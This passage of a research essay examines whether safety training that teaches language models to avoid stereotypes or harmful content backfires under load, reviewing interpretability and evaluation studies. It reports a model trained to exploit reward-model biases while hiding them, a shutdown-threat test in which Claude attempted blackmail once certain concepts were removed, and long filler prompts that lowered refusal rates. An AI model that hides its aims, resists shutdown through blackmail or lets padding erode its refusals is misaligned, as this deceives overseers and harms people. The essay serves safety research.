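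Safety training left the concepts weaker but still present, whereas an ironic effect would have made them more active than before. Some of the misbehaviour also persisted, so the avoidance was incomplete. We therefore can't infer from this result what remains inside a model that avoids the behaviour completely under ordinary conditions.

A second model comes closer to that case. Its developers taught it that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to cater to these biases and hide that it did so. "Reward" or "bias" appeared in the lens's list even when the user asked for 17 times 23, but neither word ever appeared in the list for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

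Here the concept was active even though the prompt never named it and the model didn't reveal it. The model may have been using the concept, since training had taught it to pursue the biases as well as hide them. This explanation is simpler than a monitoring process that checks for what the model must not say. It doesn't extend to a chatbot trained only to avoid a stereotype, which has no such use for the concept.

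Training can also make a model more alert to what it should avoid. In another comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. Before post-training, the lens showed words such as "pain" and "feels" at that point. Afterwards it showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", well before the model began its reply. Post-training had made the model recognise the danger in the user's message earlier. A model needs to recognise dangerous requests in order to refuse them, but it doesn't need to check its own output for forbidden ideas.

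### Why a retained representation is not a retained drive

A user may still ask a chatbot trained to avoid a stereotype why the stereotype is unfair, or paste in an advertisement that relies on it. The chatbot has to represent the stereotype to answer sensibly, so a probe would find the concept even if the chatbot had no tendency to bring it up.

The copying experiments show that a concept can be active inside a model without changing what it writes. In the "damn" experiment, the forbidden concept appeared in the lens's list in nearly every trial, and Claude copied the sentence perfectly every time. In some of the models Lindsey tested, including Claude Opus 4.1, the representation of the word they were told to think about faded to the baseline by the final layer, where it could no longer affect the output.

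An active concept may influence some tasks and not others. In a test Anthropic describes, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part of Claude that the lens reads while Claude was processing a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude did so in fluent Spanish.

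Some active concepts hold a behaviour back. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The lens showed that the model represented the scenario as "fake" and "fictional", and when Gurnee and colleagues removed these and related concepts, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Knowing only that these concepts were active would not have been enough to tell that they helped restrain the model.

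A probe or a cosine similarity calculated from the whole set of activations may mostly reflect information that has little influence on what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors by nearly the same method as Lindsey and split each one into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it between two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

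To show that a drive remains, researchers would have to intervene on the model. They could remove the representation of the stereotype from the trained chatbot while it answers ordinary questions, then count how often it voices the stereotype. If the rate fell, the representation had been pushing the model towards the stereotype despite the training. If it rose, the representation had been helping to restrain the model, perhaps as a detector. No change would suggest that the representation had little to do with the behaviour, at least in those conversations. Researchers could also repeat the test while the model handles a second task, since this load is the condition that matters for an ironic effect, and see whether the representation's role changes.

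## Whether trained avoidance gives way under load

A limited search found no experiment that trains a model to avoid a topic, gives it a second task and compares it with the same model before that training. But researchers have tested trained restraints in very long prompts, in long conversations, with different kinds of question and after further training. Few of them tested a model without the restraint training, and without that comparison it is hard to tell a lapse from an ironic effect.

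### Refusals in very long prompts

Commercial chatbots learn in post-training to refuse harmful requests. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether four of them still refuse when the prompt is very long. They used AgentHarm, a set of tasks that a model completes in several steps with simulated tools, such as a search engine. Some tasks are harmless and others involve fraud, disinformation or similar harms. The researchers added up to 200,000 tokens of filler, which was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia text related to the task or descriptions of other tasks.

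Adding random filler after a harmful task raised the refusal rate in one model and lowered it in another. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without filler and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without filler. With 200,000 tokens, its rate fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but the results section says it fell by half, which would be about 40%. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high.

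Grok refused less because it was no longer doing much of anything. Its score on harmful tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and by 200,000 tokens it could not complete even the harmless ones. This was not a lapse in avoidance, which would require the harmful behaviour to return. GPT-4.1-nano also got worse at harmless tasks, with its score falling from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals.

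DeepSeek-V3.1 came closer to a lapse. With up to 50,000 tokens of filler, it refused slightly less often and scored slightly higher on harmful tasks, but the effect reversed as the prompt approached the model's maximum length.

Hadeliya and colleagues did not test any model without safety training, so they could not have identified an ironic effect. Random filler also gives a model nothing else to do. The descriptions of other tasks come closer to a competing demand, but of the four kinds of filler they lowered GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks the most. Any loss of restraint was therefore outweighed by a loss of ability to carry out those tasks.

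### Long conversations

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, studied a kind of long context from ordinary use. They collected chatbot transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to their conversations. They selected excerpts of up to 20 messages and gave other models the real conversation up to each user message. GPT-5.1 then judged the replies. Each test used the original transcript, so a model's reply never affected what the user wrote next.

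The researchers then restored earlier parts of the conversations to the prompt. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages made delusional replies, such as endorsing a user's false belief, about 4 percentage points more common. Replies that treated the conversation as a relationship, for example by professing romantic feelings, became about 6 points more common. Sycophancy and active help with harm did not change measurably.

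Some of these changes could be lapses in trained restraint. The self-harm result is a poor example, because failing to discourage self-harm is different from producing a forbidden behaviour. Active help with harm is closer to one, but it did not measurably increase. The rise in delusional and romantic replies is a better example if training had previously reduced them, but Moore and colleagues had no untrained version of any model to show that it had.

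The study also tested older chatbots. In the main test, without the extra messages, 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies were delusional, compared with about 50% of GPT-4o's. If GPT-5.4's rate rose by a few percentage points, it would still be far below GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o is a different model with its own safety training, so the comparison can't show how GPT-5.4 would behave without its training.

Besides lengthening the prompt, the extra messages continued the same delusional conversation and included replies from the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, which the tested model received as its own. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies did more to sustain delusional content than the user's influence on the chatbot or the chatbot's influence on the user. Moore and colleagues still found an effect of length after adjusting for how often the earlier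 replies showed the behaviour in question, but that adjustment doesn't account for the user's messages or the general tone. Adding 350 messages on an unrelated topic, such as recipes, would show how much of the change comes from length alone.

Two further problems make the size of the effect uncertain. The longest condition could include only excerpts with enough earlier messages, and conversations that long may differ from the rest. The automated judging method agreed with human labels only 77.9% of the time. Results from one model may also not carry over to others. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites earlier work in which accumulated context affected the behaviour of five models differently.

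### Stereotypes that return in another form

A restraint might also fail when a question doesn't resemble the ones used in training. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that refuses to say whether a Brahmin or a Chamar (a member of a low-ranked caste) should lead a temple committee. The same model chooses "Brahmin" when given a list of castes and asked to complete the sentence "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred". They argue that safety training suppresses stereotypes in questions that look like tests of bias and leaves them intact elsewhere.

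The study tested seven models with about 45,000 prompts on gender, race, caste and six other subjects. In the explicit tasks, the model had to choose between people or judge which of two statements was more plausible. The implicit tasks included filling in blanks and completing sentences. The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference.

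| Model | Explicit tasks | Implicit tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, no reasoning | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, with reasoning | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Implicit scores are lower than explicit scores in four of the seven models, but they should be higher if training only hid stereotypes. GPT-5.4-mini, the paper's main example, scored 1.00 on the explicit test, choosing between people, and 0.57 on the implicit test, completing sentences, so its large gap is in the opposite direction from the one the claim predicts.

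Part of that gap comes from leaving refusals and other unusable replies out of the score. GPT-5.4-mini gave usable answers to 1,227 of the 2,478 decision prompts, and all of those answers were stereotypical, so about 50% of all decision prompts got a stereotypical answer. On sentence completion, it gave usable answers to 3,695 of 3,767 prompts, and about 56% of all prompts got a stereotypical answer. The two tasks give similar results when every prompt is counted.

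The scores also vary greatly among the implicit tasks. Every model scored about 0.99 on filling in blanks, but between 0.15 and 0.38 on choosing how a story should continue. The fill-in task is to pick the most logical option from a list, so a model may be reporting a well-known stereotype without endorsing it. The score would then measure knowledge of stereotypes as well as the tendency to express them.

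Refusal rates give better evidence that the training is selective. On the fill-in task, models refused 13.6% of prompts that linked race with a negative description and 3.4% of those with a positive one. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. Training seems to have made the models avoid negative stereotypes more than positive ones, although they usually answered both kinds of prompt.

These results show neither a lapse nor an ironic effect, because no second task competed with the restraint, and without untrained versions of the models we can't tell whether training raised, lowered or did not change the stereotypes in any task. Grok, which Kumar and colleagues treat as a less aligned comparison, differs from the other models in much more than its safety training. The results also differ from the rebound in people who described a second skinhead once they were free to use stereotypes, because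 a model's training still applies when the task changes.

### More bias than before training

One study, *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), did test a model, Llama 3 70B, both before and after post-training. The result looks like an ironic effect. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed with statements linking "black" to words such as "revolver" and "white" to words such as "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself.

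Post-training reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but increased biased answers to the implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give about 50%. If we count the stereotype as the target, the increase on the implicit prompts meets the definition of immediate enhancement. However, it happened without load, and Wegner's theory does not predict immediate enhancement under that condition.

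Sun and colleagues propose a cause nearly the opposite of a monitoring process. When "black" could mean a race or a colour, the trained model tended to represent it as a colour. They think this kept the model from detecting that race was involved, so its safety training had no effect. To test this in a smaller trained model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, they replaced its activations for "black" and "white" with activations from a prompt that was clearly about race. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. If monitoring for a concept made the model more likely to express it, strengthening the concept should have increased biased answers.

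It is also unclear how much of the increase has to do with race. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the trained model gave almost the same share of biased answers (93.6%). English often uses "black" for bad things, as in "black mood" or "blackmail", and the model may have followed that usage. When the prompt used names associated with Black and white people, such as DeShawn and Jake, the share fell to 38.5%.

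The base model may also have been worse at the task. It was not trained to follow instructions, and a model that often fails to follow the instructions for a pairing task will give answers closer to random. Post-training could then raise the score by making the answers more consistent, without strengthening any stereotype. A better comparison would be a model trained to follow instructions but not trained against bias.

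### A different meaning of "rebound"

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use "rebound" for something that happens during further training. They call a model elastic if a small amount of new training can largely undo earlier training that used far more data. They divide elasticity into resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the tendency of a more heavily trained model to return to that behaviour faster when trained in the opposite direction.

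Their theory compares how well a model fits its pretraining data with how well it fits the much smaller dataset used in later training. If $\Delta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{post}}$ are the losses of fit caused by a small amount of new training, and $|D_{\text{pre}}|$ and $|D_{\text{post}}|$ are the sizes of the two datasets, then, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{post}}}{\Delta_{\text{pre}}} \approx \frac{|D_{\text{pre}}|}{|D_{\text{post}}|}$$

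If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger than the later one, the model loses its fit to the later data about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end, where the weak one stretches much further under the same pull. The derivation assumes a particular distribution of data and treats the model as if it learned from all the datasets at once, whereas developers train models in stages.

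To test resistance, researchers saved three successive versions of Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B during training on each of three datasets. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones (the backward direction) and earlier versions on answers from later ones (the forward direction). Training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. The gaps ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to fairly large (0.2268 against 0.3229). This may show that models return to an earlier state more easily than they move to a later one, but the loss could also be lower because earlier versions write more predictable answers.

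To test for rebound, researchers first trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers to questions), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones (unfavourable reviews or unsafe answers). Models trained on more positive examples started out better but got worse faster during the negative training. Larger Qwen models and versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining also declined faster initially.

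A faster decline is unsurprising in a model that starts with a higher rate of favourable reviews. If one model writes 95% favourable reviews and another 75%, and the same negative training brings both down to 40%, the first loses 55 points and the second 35, although both end at the same rate. But Ji and colleagues also report that models with more positive training performed worse than the others after the negative training. This result is harder to explain by the starting point, and it resembles rebound in the psychological sense, where more avoidance of a thought is followed by more of that thought.

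Before we can call it that, we would need to know what the same negative examples do to a model with no positive training. The published comparison lacks this baseline, because even the model with the least positive training had seen 1,000 positive examples. Practice at the task could also explain the result. Training on 10,000 favourable film reviews teaches a model a lot about writing film reviews, which might help it learn to write unfavourable ones. Training another copy on 10,000 neutral reviews would test that explanation.

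Further training is also different from load. A student holding nine digits in memory is still trying to avoid thinking of the bear, and her ability to suppress the thought should return when she stops rehearsing them. Negative examples permanently change a model's weights and directly teach it the behaviour it had learned to avoid. A return towards the pretrained behaviour therefore reverses the earlier training, which a lapse under load would leave in place. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the same theory and attributes the reversal especially to examples that differ greatly from what the trained model would predict. It too concerns what a model learns from new data rather than the effects of temporary load.

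### Training a model to change the subject

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* describes an early attempt to train a model to avoid topics by steering the conversation elsewhere. The researchers had a language model write conversations in which a chatbot drifted onto a forbidden topic. The same model then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to return to a permitted topic. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the original reply as the rejected answer and the rewrite as the chosen one. The full dataset had 162,000 conversations, and the test topics did not appear in training.

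The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden topic in conversations designed to bring it up.

| Model | No ban in the prompt | Ban in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The training roughly halved mentions of a topic when the prompt banned it but did not reduce them without a ban, so the models' own tendency to bring up the topic did not change.

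The rise in the untrained 7B model, from 33% to 36%, is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably more than chance. It occurred without load, and priming by mention could explain it. The 13B model showed no rise, and training removed the problem in the 7B model. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that teaching a model to change the subject makes a ban backfire, although it did not test the models with a second task.

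A limited search found no later study that repeated this test on newer models or added load. The nearest later result is from the negation training for robots, which also taught them to follow instructions in the prompt.

The same method could create true trained avoidance. Researchers would choose one topic, leave the ban out of the prompts and train only on pairs in which the rejected reply brings up that topic. The 2024 project did not do this because each new topic would need its own dataset and model, but one topic is enough for an experiment.

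### The missing experiment

Suppose the topic is football. The experiment should start with a chatbot that already follows instructions, because a base model would struggle with a second task for reasons that have nothing to do with avoidance. Researchers would compare three versions of it:

- the original model, which mentions football in about 10% of its answers about hobbies and weekends
- a copy trained with preference pairs to avoid football, which mentions it in about 1%
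- a copy trained in the same way to avoid cooking, as a control for any general effect of the training

None of the test questions would mention football. Each version would answer them with and without a concurrent task, such as working out a multi-step sum without writing down the steps and giving the result after the answer. To confirm that the task interferes, the researchers should first check that it lowers accuracy on unrelated questions, because some of the second tasks Gupta and colleagues tried made little difference. They should also vary the task's difficulty, since a load that is too light or too heavy might produce no ironic effect.

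After three questions, the prompt would give every version permission to discuss any subject, including ones it normally avoids, again without naming football. The original model will already have mentioned football in some conversations, which would prime it to do so again, so the comparison should include only conversations where the word has not yet come up. If the original model mentions football in 10% of its answers, about 73% of its conversations would remain.

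The table shows the result each hypothesis predicts for the copy trained to avoid football. "Original" means the original model under the same conditions.

| Hypothesis | With the second task | After permission |
|---|---|---|
| Training removed the tendency | Stays near 1% | Stays near 1% |
| Training added a restraint that load does not disturb | Stays near 1% | Rises towards the original |
| Training added a restraint that load weakens | Rises, but not above the original | Rises towards the original |
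| Avoidance has an ironic effect under load | Rises above the original | No clear prediction |
| Avoidance leaves an after-effect | No clear prediction | Rises above the original |

The last two rows could both be true. If the football copy exceeds the original even without a second task, load is not needed, and an explanation like Sun and colleagues' becomes more plausible than Wegner's.

Permission to mention football may not lift a restraint built into the weights, so a rate that stays near 1% would not show that the tendency has gone. The researchers could then briefly train all three versions further on the same answers, which would mention football at the original 10% rate. If the football copy then mentioned football more often than the other two, that would be a rebound. This comparison would also supply the baseline missing from the experiments by Ji and colleagues.

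The test would need many answers, because an ironic effect might be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12%, researchers would need about 3,800 independent answers in each condition. The answers should come from many questions, and the researchers should repeat the training several times, since a single run might produce an unusual model.

Even if a clear ironic effect appeared under load, its cause would still be unknown. A probe like those in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* could show whether the concept of football is more active in the trained copy than in the original while both write about something else. Removing that activity during the second task would then show whether it contributed to the extra mentions.
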